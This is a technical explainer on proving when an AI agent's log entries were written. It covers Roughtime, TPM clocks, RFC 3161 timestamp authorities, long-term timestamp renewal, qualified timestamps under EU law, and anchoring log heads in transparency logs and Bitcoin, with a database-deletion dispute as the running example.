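A correctly signed reply can still give the wrong time. Roughtime clients therefore query at least three servers in sequence, each run by a different organisation. The first nonce is random, and each later nonce is a hash of the previous server's full reply and a new random value. A server can't sign a reply to a nonce before the nonce exists, so the chain proves the order in which the servers replied.

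Suppose that servers A, B and C each give a radius of three seconds and that A is four minutes slow. The client queries them in the same order twice:

| Order | Server | Midpoint | Earliest possible time | Latest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 14:32:10 | 14:32:07 | 14:32:13 |
| 2 | B | 14:36:10 | 14:36:07 | 14:36:13 |
| 3 | C | 14:36:11 | 14:36:08 | 14:36:14 |
| 4 | A | 14:32:12 | 14:32:09 | 14:32:15 |
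| 5 | B | 14:36:12 | 14:36:09 | 14:36:15 |
| 6 | C | 14:36:13 | 14:36:10 | 14:36:16 |

For every pair of replies, the earliest possible time of the earlier reply must not be after the latest possible time of the later one. The first three replies pass, because four minutes could have passed between A's answer and B's. The fourth reply, from A, fails because it came after C's, but its latest possible time is 14:32:15 and C's earliest possible time is 14:36:08. Without the second round, nobody could prove a contradiction if the first server's clock was slow or the last server's clock was fast.

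The client can then submit a *malfeasance report* with the requests, the replies and the random values that link them. Anyone with the servers' public keys can verify the report, which proves that at least one server gave a wrong time. The fact that B and C agree suggests that A is at fault, but the clocks of B and C could both be fast.

Someone then has to judge the report and remove the bad server from the lists that clients use. Ladd and Dansarie leave this process out of the protocol, although they call it essential for security. They mention one simple possibility, an online forum where people would review the evidence. In the reviewer comments collected on the IETF's *Roughtime* (2026) page, Roman Danyliw complains that the passage on maintaining server lists gives implementers nothing they can act on.

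Stolen keys are a particular risk for old logs. Someone who steals a server's temporary key after it has expired can still use it to backdate a reply to the period when the key was valid. Ladd and Dansarie suggest querying several servers, so that a forger would need a key from each. A quantum computer could also forge Roughtime's signatures, which matters if a log has to remain credible for decades.

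The IETF's steering group (IESG) approved Roughtime as an Experimental RFC in March 2026, but the RFC has apparently not been published yet. Minutes from the IETF (2026) show that on 21 July it was still with the RFC Editor, who prepares documents for publication. The working group's mailing list at the IETF (2026) has an announcement of a different standard on 14 August, but none of a Roughtime RFC as of 1 October.

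Roughtime already has several implementations and some public servers, so an operator can try it now. In tests around the July meeting, though, differences between draft versions still kept some programs from working together, and few supported TCP, the fallback for networks that block UDP. *Taistamp* (Mery and Nagy, 2026) proposes a simpler alternative, in which a web server returns the time with an optional signature. It is an individual proposal, not an IETF standard.

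### The clock in a TPM

A *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) is a security chip, or protected firmware that does the same job, in most modern PCs and servers. It holds private keys that other software can use but cannot copy. It also has a clock, and on request it signs a reading together with data that the caller supplies, such as a log head. Under the TPM 2.0 standard, the signed statement includes these values:

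| Value | Meaning | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Milliseconds since the TPM last started | The owner can make it run slightly faster or slower, but cannot set it |
| Clock | Milliseconds for which the TPM has had power, kept across restarts | The owner can also move it forward, but can move it back only by clearing the TPM |
| Reset count | Number of full restarts | It rises with each one; clearing the TPM sets it to zero |
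| Restart count | Number of times the machine has resumed from sleep or hibernation since the last full restart | It rises with each one; a full restart or clearing the TPM sets it to zero |

A "safe" flag accompanies these values and shows whether Clock could have repeated earlier readings. The TPM saves Clock to permanent memory only now and then, so after a sudden power loss Clock may restart from an older value and give the same readings again.

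A TPM can show that two readings were ten minutes apart by its own clock, but not whether they were taken on Tuesday or Wednesday. A recorder can link that clock to calendar time by placing a Roughtime reply between two TPM readings. It first gets a signed reading from the TPM, say Time = 5,000.0 seconds, and derives the Roughtime nonce from it. The reply gives 14:36:10 with a radius of 3 seconds. The recorder then has the TPM sign a second reading, 5,000.5 seconds, together with a hash of the reply. The server must therefore have processed the request between the two readings.

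Suppose the TPM later signs a log head at 5,600.0 seconds. If its clock runs at exactly the right speed, it signed between 14:46:06.5 and 14:46:13. But if the clock could be 5% slow, a verifier has to move the latest possible time to about 14:46:45. This uncertainty grows the longer the recorder waits before obtaining another outside reply.

The two counters let a verifier detect a simple forgery. An operator could restart the machine, wait until Time reached 5,600.0 again and have the TPM sign an altered log head with that reading. But the reset count would then be one higher than in the first readings, and a verifier who compared them would notice. If both counts are unchanged, the TPM has run without interruption, unless the owner has cleared it in the meantime.

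An owner who clears the TPM can bring the reset count back to its old value by restarting the machine often enough. The counters are therefore good evidence against an intruder who lacks the owner's password for the TPM, but weaker evidence against a dishonest operator. The operator may also have physical access to the chip. In a rented virtual machine, the TPM is usually a program run by the cloud company. The operator can't open it up, but the verifier has to trust the cloud company.

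### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

A *secure enclave* is an area of memory that the processor protects from all other software, including the operating system. A *confidential virtual machine* gives an entire virtual machine similar protection against the host. Both can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement that identifies the program that started inside. A verifier can therefore check that the operator hasn't replaced a recorder running in either one with a different program.

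The host still controls when the protected program runs, which makes it hard for the program to keep reliable time. Intel's SGX enclaves once had a trusted time service that counted whole seconds, but the enclave's requests passed through software on the host, which could delay them. Intel later removed the service from its Linux software. On newer processors, an SGX enclave can read the processor's *time-stamp counter*, which rises at a steady rate, but the software that manages virtual machines can alter the value the enclave reads.

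Confidential virtual machines can protect the processor's time-stamp counter from the host. Intel's TDX does this, and so does AMD's SEV-SNP with an option called Secure TSC. A recorder running in such a machine can measure how long a Roughtime reply took, even if the host pauses the recorder while it waits. The recorder still has to get the date from outside, because the counter only measures elapsed time.

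Even with a protected counter, a recorder can log the wrong time if the host pauses its virtual machine. For example, the recorder reads the time as 14:32:07, and the host then pauses the machine for four minutes. When the recorder resumes, it passes on the deletion command at 14:36:07 but writes 14:32:07 in the entry. The timestamp is four minutes early, although nobody has modified the recorder and its clock was right.

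The recorder can guard against such pauses by reading the clock twice, before it sends a tool call and after it receives the result. If both readings are right and the result is genuine, the action happened between the two readings. A pause makes this interval longer but can't move the action outside it. In the example, the entry would show an interval from 14:32:07 to some time after 14:36:07. The verifier would then know that the deletion could have come before or after the withdrawal, instead of relying on a single false time.

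The order of steps also matters when the recorder itself dates the entry. If it reads the time before completing the entry, that time shows only the earliest the entry could have been completed. To establish the latest, the recorder has to complete and hash the entry first, then have the hash signed together with a time.

### An honest clock and a distant verifier

Suppose the operator's server in the database dispute used NTS, its clock was accurate to a few milliseconds, and the recorder logged the correct time, 14:32:07. The client's auditor still receives only a file containing that time. A dishonest operator could have produced the same file, so the accurate clock gives the auditor no evidence that the recorded time is correct.

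A clock reading becomes evidence only if a component that neither the agent nor the operator controls signs it together with the log entry or a log head. A cloud company can provide such a component. In Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for instance, Amazon's system signs an attestation that contains the time, along with data chosen by the program in the enclave, such as a log head. An auditor who trusts Amazon can then rely on the time without trusting the operator.

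A Roughtime server can do the same without any special hardware. Lindeberg, writing for Netnod, which runs internet infrastructure in Sweden, points out that the protocol can timestamp arbitrary data. The recorder hashes the log head together with a random value and uses the result as the nonce in its request. If it had sent this request straight after writing entry 4,217, and the server had replied with *S* = 14:32:08 and *r* = 3 seconds, the entry would have existed by 14:32:11. The round-trip time doesn't affect this bound, because the log head was already in the request when the server processed it. The operator could then have shown that the entry existed almost three minutes before the withdrawal, provided it kept the request, the random value and the signed reply.

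## Signed timestamps from an outside authority

A *timestamp authority* (TSA) is an outside service that produces evidence by signing a hash together with the current time. A Roughtime server can also sign a hash this way, but Roughtime was designed for setting clocks. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, defines the standard protocol.

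### The request and the token

To get a timestamp for entry 4,217, the recorder sends the TSA a short request with these main fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Hash | The hash of the data, here b27e, and the name of the hash function |
| Policy (optional) | The set of TSA rules under which the recorder wants the timestamp |
| Nonce (optional) | A large random number, for example of 64 bits |
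| Certificate flag | Whether the TSA should include its certificate in the reply |

The TSA receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the database or the deletion. Adams and colleagues forbid it to examine the hash beyond checking its length, or to identify the requester in its reply. It should refuse a hash function that it knows to be weak, and it can return an error if its own time source is unavailable. Otherwise it returns a signed *token*:

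| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A registered number | The rules under which the TSA issued the token |
| Hash | b27e | Copied from the request |
| Serial number | 90331 | Unique among this TSA's tokens |
| Time | 14:32:09 UTC, with the date | When the TSA created the token |
| Accuracy (optional) | 1 second | How far the time may be from true UTC |
| Ordering | False | Whether the times alone show the order of this TSA's tokens |
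| Nonce | The number from the request | Required if the request contained one |

This token's time is accurate to within one second, so the TSA created the token between 14:32:08 and 14:32:10. The latest bound for the entry is therefore *L* = 14:32:10, the stated time plus the accuracy. If the accuracy field is missing, the verifier has to find the accuracy elsewhere, such as in the TSA's policy, and shouldn't assume that the error is zero.

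The ordering flag matters when two tokens have almost the same time. If it is false and both tokens have an accuracy of one second, their order is certain only if their times are more than two seconds apart. If it is true, a verifier can order any two tokens from that TSA by their times. An operator with a hash chain doesn't need the flag for its own entries, because the chain already gives their order. The flag could help if the client also kept a log and had the same TSA timestamp it.

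When the token arrives, the recorder makes several checks:

1. The reply reports success, and the token contains the hash and hash function that the recorder sent.
2. The signature is valid and comes from the right TSA, whose certificate permits that key to sign timestamps and nothing else.
3. The nonce matches the one in the request, or the time agrees with a clock that the recorder trusts.
4. Nobody has revoked the TSA's certificate, and the policy is acceptable.

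The client's auditor recomputes the log entry's hash, compares it with the hash in the token, and then checks the signature and the certificate. By the time of the audit, the certificate may have expired and the TSA may have closed, so the operator should store the certificate and its revocation status with the token.

### What the nonce protects against

Suppose the agent is idle from 14:00 to 15:00, so its log head doesn't change. At 15:00 the recorder asks for a new token, and someone on the network sends back a copy of the token from 14:00. The hash is correct and the signature is valid, so a recorder without a reliable clock could believe it is still 14:00. If the recorder put a fresh nonce in its request, it will see that the old token doesn't contain that nonce.

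As protection against delay attacks, Adams and colleagues also advise a recorder that relies on the nonce alone to distrust slow replies.

The nonce doesn't show when the entry was made. The recorder chooses it and puts it in the request, not in the entry, so a dishonest operator could send the hash of a week-old entry with a new nonce. The operator also knows the nonce in advance, so it can't serve as a challenge from the client. To prove that an entry was made no earlier than a given time, the entry itself must contain an unpredictable value from an outside source.

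### Why a token gives only a latest bound

The token proves that the hash b27e existed by 14:32:10, but the entry could have been a second old or a year old by then. Haber and Stornetta (1991) acknowledged in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* that if any time can pass between writing a document and timestamping it, the timestamp is evidence only that nobody has backdated the document.

If the recorder asks late, the token has a late time. For an entry written at 14:32:07, and a TSA that answers at once with an accuracy of one second, the results are as follows:

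| Time of request | Latest bound | Use to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32:09 | 14:32:10 | Shows that the entry existed almost three minutes before the withdrawal |
| 14:34:30 | 14:34:31 | Still shows that it existed before the withdrawal |
| 14:40:00 | 14:40:01 | Doesn't show whether it existed before the withdrawal |

All three bounds are true. Delay makes a bound looser but can't make it false, so neither the agent nor the operator can backdate an entry by waiting.

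A dishonest operator can still benefit from choosing what to submit. At 14:32 it could get one token for a log that contains the deletion and another for a log that doesn't, then later produce whichever suits it. Both tokens would be genuine, and the TSA would have no reason to notice. The operator could also write the entry and get its token at 14:32, then delete the table at 14:36. The token would correctly date an entry that recorded the deletion four minutes before it happened.

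The operator could also wait to request a timestamp token until it has decided which version of events to give. The client can count a missing token against the operator only if the two have agreed on a schedule. If the contract requires a request every minute, the operator has to explain a gap from 14:31 to 14:37.

### One request a minute

A busy agent might write a log entry every second. Requesting a token for each entry would be slow and, with a commercial TSA, possibly expensive. Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company could collect the hashes of a day's documents in a log and have only the log timestamped.

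The recorder can use a Merkle tree to timestamp each minute's entries together. At 14:33:00, for example, it hashes the 60 entries from 14:32:00 to 14:32:59, combines the hashes into one root, and sends the root to the TSA. All 60 entries share the token that the TSA returns, so the recorder makes 60 requests an hour instead of 3,600. A tree with six levels has room for 64 entries, so the proof for any one entry needs at most six hashes, or 192 bytes with SHA-256.

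If the TSA signs within a second and its accuracy is one second, the latest bound for every entry in the batch is 14:33:02. An entry from 14:32:07 has a looser bound than it would with its own token, but the bound is still almost two minutes before the withdrawal. Other intervals give different results:

| Interval | Requests per hour | Largest proof per entry | Longest wait before the request |
|---|---|---|---|
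| 1 second | 3,600 | None | 1 second |
| 10 seconds | 360 | 4 hashes (128 bytes) | 10 seconds |
| 1 minute | 60 | 6 hashes (192 bytes) | 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 1 | 12 hashes (384 bytes) | 1 hour |

Since the proofs stay short, the interval between requests should depend on how precise the times must be and how large a compromise window the operator can accept. With one request a minute, an intruder who takes over the recorder just before a request can rewrite almost a minute of entries.

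Timestamping the root also lets the operator disclose or delete entries individually. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) points out that deleting one item doesn't affect the proofs for the others. The operator could therefore erase an entry that contains personal data, keep its hash, and still prove when the rest existed.

The agent doesn't have to wait for the TSA, because the recorder can send requests in the background. If the TSA is offline for ten minutes, the recorder can keep the roots and submit them afterwards, but the time bounds for that period will be looser.

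### When the authority is wrong

A TSA's clock produces a false latest bound only when it is slow. If the clock is four minutes slow, an entry written at 14:36:09 gets a token for 14:32:09, and the verifier will wrongly conclude that the entry existed before the withdrawal. If the clock is four minutes fast, an entry submitted at 14:32:09 gets a token for 14:36:09. The entry did exist by then, so the bound is true, but it is too late to help the operator.

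A stolen signing key does more damage, because the thief can put any time in a token. Someone who steals the key in 2028 can make a validly signed token for an afternoon in 2026. Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, including the genuine ones. If the TSA instead retires a key that hasn't been stolen, it revokes its certificate and gives a harmless reason, such as a replacement key, and tokens issued before the revocation remain valid. If it gives no reason, verifiers have to treat every token signed with the key as invalid.

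Adams and colleagues mention two ways to limit the damage from a stolen key. The TSA can keep a record of every token it has issued, which may help separate genuine tokens from forged ones, or the recorder can get tokens for the same hash from two TSAs.

When two TSAs each give a latest time by which an entry existed, a cautious verifier should use the later of the two. Suppose one gives 14:32:10 and the other gives 14:36:12. If at least one TSA is right, the entry existed by 14:36:12. Under this rule, a forger who wants the verifier to accept a time before 14:35:00 has to corrupt both TSAs or steal both keys.

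The TSA may also be dishonest. An operator could pay it to sign a new version of entry 4,217 with yesterday's time, and the RFC 3161 token would not reveal this. Buldas, Laud and colleagues (1998) note in *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes* that users of such a service have to trust it unconditionally.

### Linking each timestamp to earlier ones

Haber and Stornetta had already proposed a remedy in 1991, ten years before RFC 3161. Their timestamping service puts information about the previous request into each new certificate. For request number *n*, it signs

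*C<sub>n</sub>* = (*n*, *t<sub>n</sub>*, *ID<sub>n</sub>*, *y<sub>n</sub>*, *L<sub>n</sub>*)

where *t<sub>n</sub>* is the time, *ID<sub>n</sub>* identifies the customer and *y<sub>n</sub>* is the hash that the customer submitted. The link *L<sub>n</sub>* contains the previous request's time, customer and hash, together with a hash of the previous link:

*L<sub>n</sub>* = (*t*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, *ID*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, *y*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, *H*(*L*<sub>*n*−1</sub>))

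This is a hash chain like the one in the agent's log, except that its entries come from many unrelated customers. After each new request, the service also tells the previous customer who made it.

Suppose the database operator's request is number 500 and a hospital's is number 501. The hospital's certificate contains the operator's hash. If the operator later wants to substitute a different hash for number 500, the service can sign a new certificate, but the hospital's certificate will still contain the original hash. A suspicious client can ask the hospital for its certificate, then ask customer 502, and so on. The service can't give a request a future date either, because it would need the hashes of requests it hasn't received yet.

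The service could still invent a false chain with imaginary customers, long enough that even the most persistent challenger would give up before reaching the end. Verifiers might also check only the stated time and not follow the links. Mike Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* (1998) demonstrated a collusion attack on the scheme that works in that case.

Haber and Stornetta also described a version without a central service. The document's hash seeds a pseudorandom generator that picks *k* other users to sign the hash with the time. If a fraction ε of users is dishonest, a forger has to try about ε<sup>−*k*</sup> versions of the document to find one that selects only accomplices. With half the users dishonest and *k* = 80, that is about 10<sup>24</sup> attempts. But the chosen users have to respond promptly, which makes the scheme harder to run than a central service.

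### Publishing the links

Publishing a chain's current hash in a newspaper makes a false chain much harder to pass off as genuine, because a dishonest service would have to alter copies in libraries and homes to replace the hash. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and shows photographs from 2018 of Haber with the then-current hash in the *New York Times*.

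Buldas and colleagues turned this into a full system with stated security requirements and proofs. The service works in rounds:

1. It links each request to earlier ones and gives the customer a signed timestamp at once.
2. At the end of the round, it computes one value that depends on every request in the round and on the previous round's value.
3. It publishes that value, for example in a newspaper.
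4. It sends each customer the hashes that connect their timestamp to the published value, and the customer checks them.

The signature is needed only until the customer has made the last check. If the links are wrong, the customer can use the signed reply as evidence against the service. After the last check, the timestamp depends on the hashes and the published value, so someone who steals the signing key can't add a timestamp to an old round.

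The service can also disprove a false claim that it issued a particular timestamp in a round. It produces all the timestamps from that round and shows that they give the published value.

In a simple chain, comparing two timestamps that are a million places apart takes about a million steps. Buldas and colleagues therefore link each timestamp to the previous one and to another further back. The path between any two of the first 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 timestamps then has at most 3*k* − 5 links. For just over a million timestamps (*k* = 20), the maximum is 55 links.

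Like the chain in the agent's log, the service's chain proves order but not that the stated times are right. To check the times, Buldas and colleagues suggest that verifiers submit their own random values at times they know. If the client had submitted one at 14:35:00, and the link for entry 4,217 came after it in the chain, a token time of 14:32 for that entry would be false.

Publishing more often leaves the service less time to help an operator backdate entries. Suppose it publishes at midnight and agrees at 18:00 to backdate an entry to 14:32. It can rebuild the chain from 14:32 onwards, and only customers who received timestamps that afternoon could expose it. If it made the same change after midnight, anyone who checked the chain against the published value would detect it. Daily publication therefore protects well against an operator that alters its log weeks later, but less well against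 one that acts the same afternoon. Public ledgers can reduce the delay from a day to minutes or hours.

### Keeping a timestamp valid for decades

A log may have to remain credible long after the TSA's certificate expires. Gondrom and colleagues mention signed data that organisations must archive for 30 years or more. In that time, mathematicians may also find ways to forge the signatures or produce two inputs with the same hash.

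Haber and Stornetta observed that timestamps are unusually sensitive to the discovery of weaknesses in cryptographic functions. If someone breaks the hash function behind a timestamp, every timestamp that used it comes into question, whereas yesterday's bank transfers are still valid if someone breaks the function that protects them. Their solution is to timestamp the old timestamp again with a newer method before anyone can break the old method.

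Gondrom and colleagues standardised this as RFC 4998, which distinguishes two kinds of renewal:

| Renewal | When the operator needs it | What gets a new timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp renewal | The TSA's certificate is about to expire, or its signature method is becoming weak | The old timestamp |
| Hash-tree renewal | The hash function in the Merkle tree is becoming weak | The old timestamps and all the original data, hashed again with a new function |

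Suppose the operator gets a token for entry 4,217 in 2026 and renews it in 2029, shortly before the first TSA's certificate expires. In 2040, someone learns to forge the first TSA's signatures. The newer token proves that the older one already existed in 2029, when nobody could have forged it. The verifier can still accept the 2026 time, provided the newer token is sound.

Timestamp renewal takes little work. At one request a minute, an agent collects 525,600 tokens in a year, and the operator can put them all in one Merkle tree and renew them with a single request. Hash-tree renewal takes much more work because it needs every original entry. If the operator has deleted an entry and kept only its old hash, the operator can't renew the proof for that entry.

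The operator has to renew a timestamp before the old method fails. Once forgery is possible, a new token shows only that the old token existed on the day of renewal, and somebody could have forged it by then. T-Systems' *Renewal of timestamps (resigning)*, the documentation for an archiving product, recommends renewing regularly, for instance every two years, instead of waiting for warnings about weak algorithms. It also recommends keeping parallel trees with different hash functions. Bouncy Castle, an open-source cryptography library, includes software for both kinds of renewal.

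### Post-quantum timestamps

A large enough quantum computer could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that TSAs commonly use. Known quantum attacks weaken hash functions much less, so a published chain of hash links would keep most of its value. Haber and Stornetta noted that such a chain can constrain times without any signatures. The operator needs to have an ordinary token renewed with a *post-quantum* signature, one designed to withstand quantum computers, before a large enough machine exists.

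The US standards agency NIST has standardised two suitable signature methods, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Dilly and Martina (2026) tested both in *A Post-Quantum Evidence Layer for Incremental Migration of Legacy Digital Signature Systems*. They issued 280 RFC 3161 tokens with each signature scheme on one computer and measured the size of a complete evidence record, which also contains certificates. These are four of their results:

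| Signature | Median time to issue a token | Size of one evidence record |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, 4,096 bits | 29 ms | 10 KiB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 6 ms | 30 KiB |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128F | 147 ms | 94 KiB |
| SLH-DSA-SHAKE-256F | 436.5 ms | 265 KiB |

None of these times would matter for an agent that requests one token a minute. Storing its 1,440 records a day would take about 14 MiB with RSA and 42 MiB with ML-DSA-65, which is also manageable. SLH-DSA is slower and produces larger signatures, but its security rests on hash functions instead of the newer lattice mathematics behind ML-DSA. An operator could keep both kinds of token in case researchers find a weakness in one of the schemes.

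Finding a TSA that offers these signatures is harder. Dilly and Martina found no post-quantum service that met their technical requirements, so they issued the tokens themselves, without an independent source of time. Entrust's *Timestamping Authority integration report* lists three versions of ML-DSA among the keys that its product can use, but Entrust sells that product for customers to run on their own premises. An operator that uses it to timestamp its own agent's log gets a post-quantum signature, but no outside party confirms the time.

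Slides by Da Pieve (2026) of the European Commission give the EU's timetable for the change. Member states should have plans by the end of 2026, high-risk uses should migrate by December 2030, and all other uses should migrate by the end of 2035. An operator whose logs must last beyond then can use an ordinary TSA today, but should plan to renew the tokens.

### Qualified timestamps in EU law

The EU's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and trust services, gives some timestamps a special legal status. A *qualified* timestamp comes from a provider that national supervisors have approved. Article 41, as reproduced by Better Regulation, contains three rules:

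- A court may not reject a timestamp solely because it is electronic or because it isn't qualified.
- A qualified timestamp enjoys a presumption that its date and time are accurate and that the data attached to it is intact.
- Every member state must recognise a qualified timestamp issued in another.

With a qualified timestamp, the court presumes that the TSA's clock was right, and the client would normally have to produce evidence that it was wrong. The court can also consider an ordinary timestamp, but the operator has to persuade it that the TSA was reliable. *Trust Services*, the relevant chapter of the UK's post-Brexit version of the regulation, keeps the first two rules but removes the one on recognition between member states.

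*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) sets out technical standards for qualified timestamps. Providers that follow them are presumed to comply with the law, though they may show compliance in other ways. The standards use RFC 3161 over an encrypted web connection. A provider has to keep its signing key in certified hardware, scan for vulnerabilities every quarter and commission a penetration test (a simulated attack) at least once a year. These measures make key theft less likely but don't link the tokens to one another, so the client still has to rely on supervision to prevent collusion.

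The Commission also ties the permitted algorithms to a list called *Agreed Cryptographic Mechanisms*. The list is still changing. A draft of version 3 was open for comment until the end of July 2026, according to *Participate to the public review of the new draft* (2026), an announcement by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

A token presented as qualified must contain a marker to that effect. The Estonian provider SK ID Solutions announced in *Timestamping service new extension called Qualified Certificate Statements (qcStatements)* (2026) that its tokens would include the marker from 29 June 2026. A verifier should still check that the provider was qualified when it issued the token, because anyone can put the marker in their own tokens.

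In the database dispute, the presumption would apply to the time in the token and to the hash that the recorder submitted. If the operator used one-minute batches, a court would presume that entry 4,217 existed when the TSA signed the root, shortly after 14:33:00. The time inside the entry, 14:32:07, and the statement that the agent deleted the table then would still be only the operator's claims.

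## Anchoring the log in public ledgers

A timestamp token stays in the operator's files, so a dishonest operator can obtain tokens for two versions of its log and show only one. This is harder if the operator has to publish each log head where outsiders can see it. An *anchor* is a log head published in a record that the operator cannot rewrite. That record may be a transparency log, which one organisation runs and others check, or a blockchain, which many independent computers maintain together.

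### Publishing a batch

In the database dispute, the recorder could anchor its log once a minute:

1. It closes a batch at 14:33:00. The last entry in the batch is number 4,217.
2. It builds a Merkle tree over the batch and computes the root.
3. It publishes the root.
4. It stores the entries, their inclusion proofs, and whatever the ledger returns to show where the root is.
5. Months later, the client's auditor uses the inclusion proof to compute the root from entry 4,217 and checks that the ledger contains it.

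The auditor gets the entry and the proof from the operator but reads the root from the ledger. If the operator has altered the entry since 14:33, the root computed from the entry and proof won't match the one in the ledger.

### How the interval sets the compromise window

If the recorder closes a batch every *b* seconds and the ledger takes *d* seconds to publish a root, the compromise window, during which an intruder can still rewrite entries, is at most

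*W* = *b* + *d*

With a batch every minute and a delay of five seconds, an intruder has at most 65 seconds to change an entry before the ledger publishes the root that covers it. If the ledger publishes one root at 14:32:05 and the next at 14:33:05, an intruder who breaks in at 14:32:40 can replace entry 4,217 before the recorder closes the batch, and the anchor will commit to the forgery. By 14:33:10 the root is already public, and a replaced entry would not match it.

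Closing batches more often hardly helps if publication takes 44 minutes, as it can with Bitcoin. While the first root is waiting to be published, an intruder can submit the root of an altered batch and delete the proof for the original. The recorder can protect against this by also sending each root to the client immediately, because the intruder can't take that copy back.

Some recorders close a batch after a fixed number of entries. A batch of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill at one entry per second, but almost 17 hours at one entry every ten minutes. It is therefore safer to close a batch after a set number of entries or a set time, whichever comes first.

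*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a position paper without an evaluation, suggests anchoring routine messages in periodic batches and individually or immediately anchoring high-impact events, such as external tool calls, changes of privileges and human approvals. For a deletion, the harness could wait for the ledger's reply before it sends the command. The record of the request would then be safe before the agent acted, and a few seconds' delay would rarely matter.

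### Receipts from a transparency log

A *transparency log*, such as those of Certificate Transparency, keeps its entries in an append-only Merkle tree that outsiders can check. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, generalise the idea to any signed statement. The IETF published their architecture in 2026 as RFC 9943, and its short name is SCITT. Its examples come from software supply chains, but an operator could register the root of an agent's log in the same way:

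1. The operator signs a statement containing the root and sends it to the log service.
2. The service checks the signature and applies its published rules on what it accepts.
3. It adds the statement to its tree.
4. It returns a *receipt*, a signed proof that the statement is in the tree.

A verifier who has the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The verifier has to trust at least one service that issued a receipt, so an operator may register the same root with several services.

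The log makes it risky for the operator to commit to two versions. If the operator registers two different roots for the 14:33 batch, both stay in the log under the operator's name, and anyone with access can list everything the operator has registered. But the operator could register each root with a different service, so the client needs to know in advance which service is authoritative.

Birkholz and colleagues point out that an operator can also register only some of its statements, or none. They advise verifiers to accept a statement only if it has a receipt from a service the verifier trusts. They allow a service whose signing key has been stolen to roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue fresh receipts. An operator whose root was logged after that point would need other evidence of the root's date, which is a good reason to get a timestamp token as well.

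### Witnesses and equivocation

The log service could also be dishonest. It might keep one tree with both of the operator's roots and another with only the convenient root, and show the client the second tree. Showing different versions of one log to different verifiers is called *equivocation*, and each version looks correct on its own.

A *witness* is an outside party that signs the log's heads after checking them. Suppose a witness has signed the head of a tree with 10,000 statements. The service later sends it a head for 10,060 statements with a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the proof shows that the first 10,000 statements are unchanged. If the service then asks it to sign the head of the other tree, the witness refuses because no valid proof can connect that head to the one it last signed.

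The service could look for different witnesses to sign each tree's head. Verifiers can prevent this by agreeing on a list of *M* witnesses and accepting only heads that at least *N* of them have signed. Two conflicting heads need 2*N* signatures between them, so at least 2*N* − *M* witnesses must have signed both. With 15 witnesses and a quorum of 10, the service would need at least five dishonest witnesses to get both heads accepted.

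According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but a group is needed to show that everyone sees the same log. Witnesses don't examine what the entries contain, so they would also sign a head that covers a false record of the deletion.

An operator can have its log witnessed today, but mostly by test services. transparency.dev reports that volunteers host 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small open-hardware witnesses, but a single team at Google is responsible for all of them. Google lists one witness for development and one for staging (the last trial stage before normal service), and says its production witness is still in preparation. Geomys warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its witness is likely to encounter bugs and that no engineer is on call for it. IPng Networks also lists testing and staging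 witnesses in *Certificate Transparency*, and promises to support the testing one until December 2029. A verifier can use signatures from several of these witness operators as supporting evidence, but a contract shouldn't depend on their availability.

Witnesses can also check an operator's own log directly. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an early IETF draft, proposes that the operator keep its log locally and send small signed log heads to outside witnesses, who compare them with earlier ones. This removes the need for a service in the middle, but the client has to find witnesses that the operator doesn't control.

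### Whose clock dates a transparency log

A receipt proves that a statement is in the log, but the log's timestamp may be much weaker evidence of when the statement was added. Under RFC 9943, the registration time is the time the service reports for adding the statement.

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, has a public log called Rekor. Sigstore's *Timestamps* explains that the first version of Rekor took the time from its own internal clock, which outsiders couldn't verify. Rekor signed that time when it replied but did not include it in the data in the tree. Whoever ran the log could therefore change a recorded time later without invalidating any hash, and a witness would not have noticed because the log head would have stayed the same.

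Rekor's second version no longer returns a signed time. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* tells users to get one from a separate timestamp authority. The log is then evidence of what the operator registered, while the date comes from the authority's timestamp token. In the database dispute, the operator could timestamp the 14:33 root first and register it afterwards. Rekor v2 batches requests and takes a few seconds to reply, but this delay doesn't affect the date, because the token already shows the latest time the root could have been created.

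Software that checks these records has to know which times are signed. OSV's *sigstore has insufficient validation of integration timestamp during verification* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes a flaw in older versions of Sigstore's Python client, which in some cases accepted the log's time even if no signature covered it. OSV rates the flaw as low severity, but it would be serious in a dispute where minutes matter. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a stricter tool, which refuses to sign for Rekor v2 unless the user has configured a timestamp authority.

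Witnesses can also provide an independent time. The commonly used signature format covers both the log head and the witness's own clock reading, and slides from an IETF meeting (2024) list timestamping among the guarantees a witness can offer. If ten witnesses sign a head at about 14:33:10, an operator would have to corrupt a quorum of them to backdate it.

### From a hash to a Bitcoin block

Bitcoin's ledger has no central operator. Computers called *miners* compete to add a block of transactions about every ten minutes, and producing a valid block takes a lot of computation. Each block contains the hash of the previous one, so an attacker who wanted to change an old block would have to redo the computation for that block and all later ones, and overtake the miners still extending the chain.

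OpenTimestamps is an open protocol for placing hashes in Bitcoin. Fassbender (2026), in *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services*, describes how a hash gets from the user to a block:

1. The recorder sends the hash of its log head to one or more *calendar servers*.
2. Each calendar server combines the hashes it receives into a Merkle tree and returns a provisional proof.
3. The calendar server puts the 32-byte root in a Bitcoin transaction.
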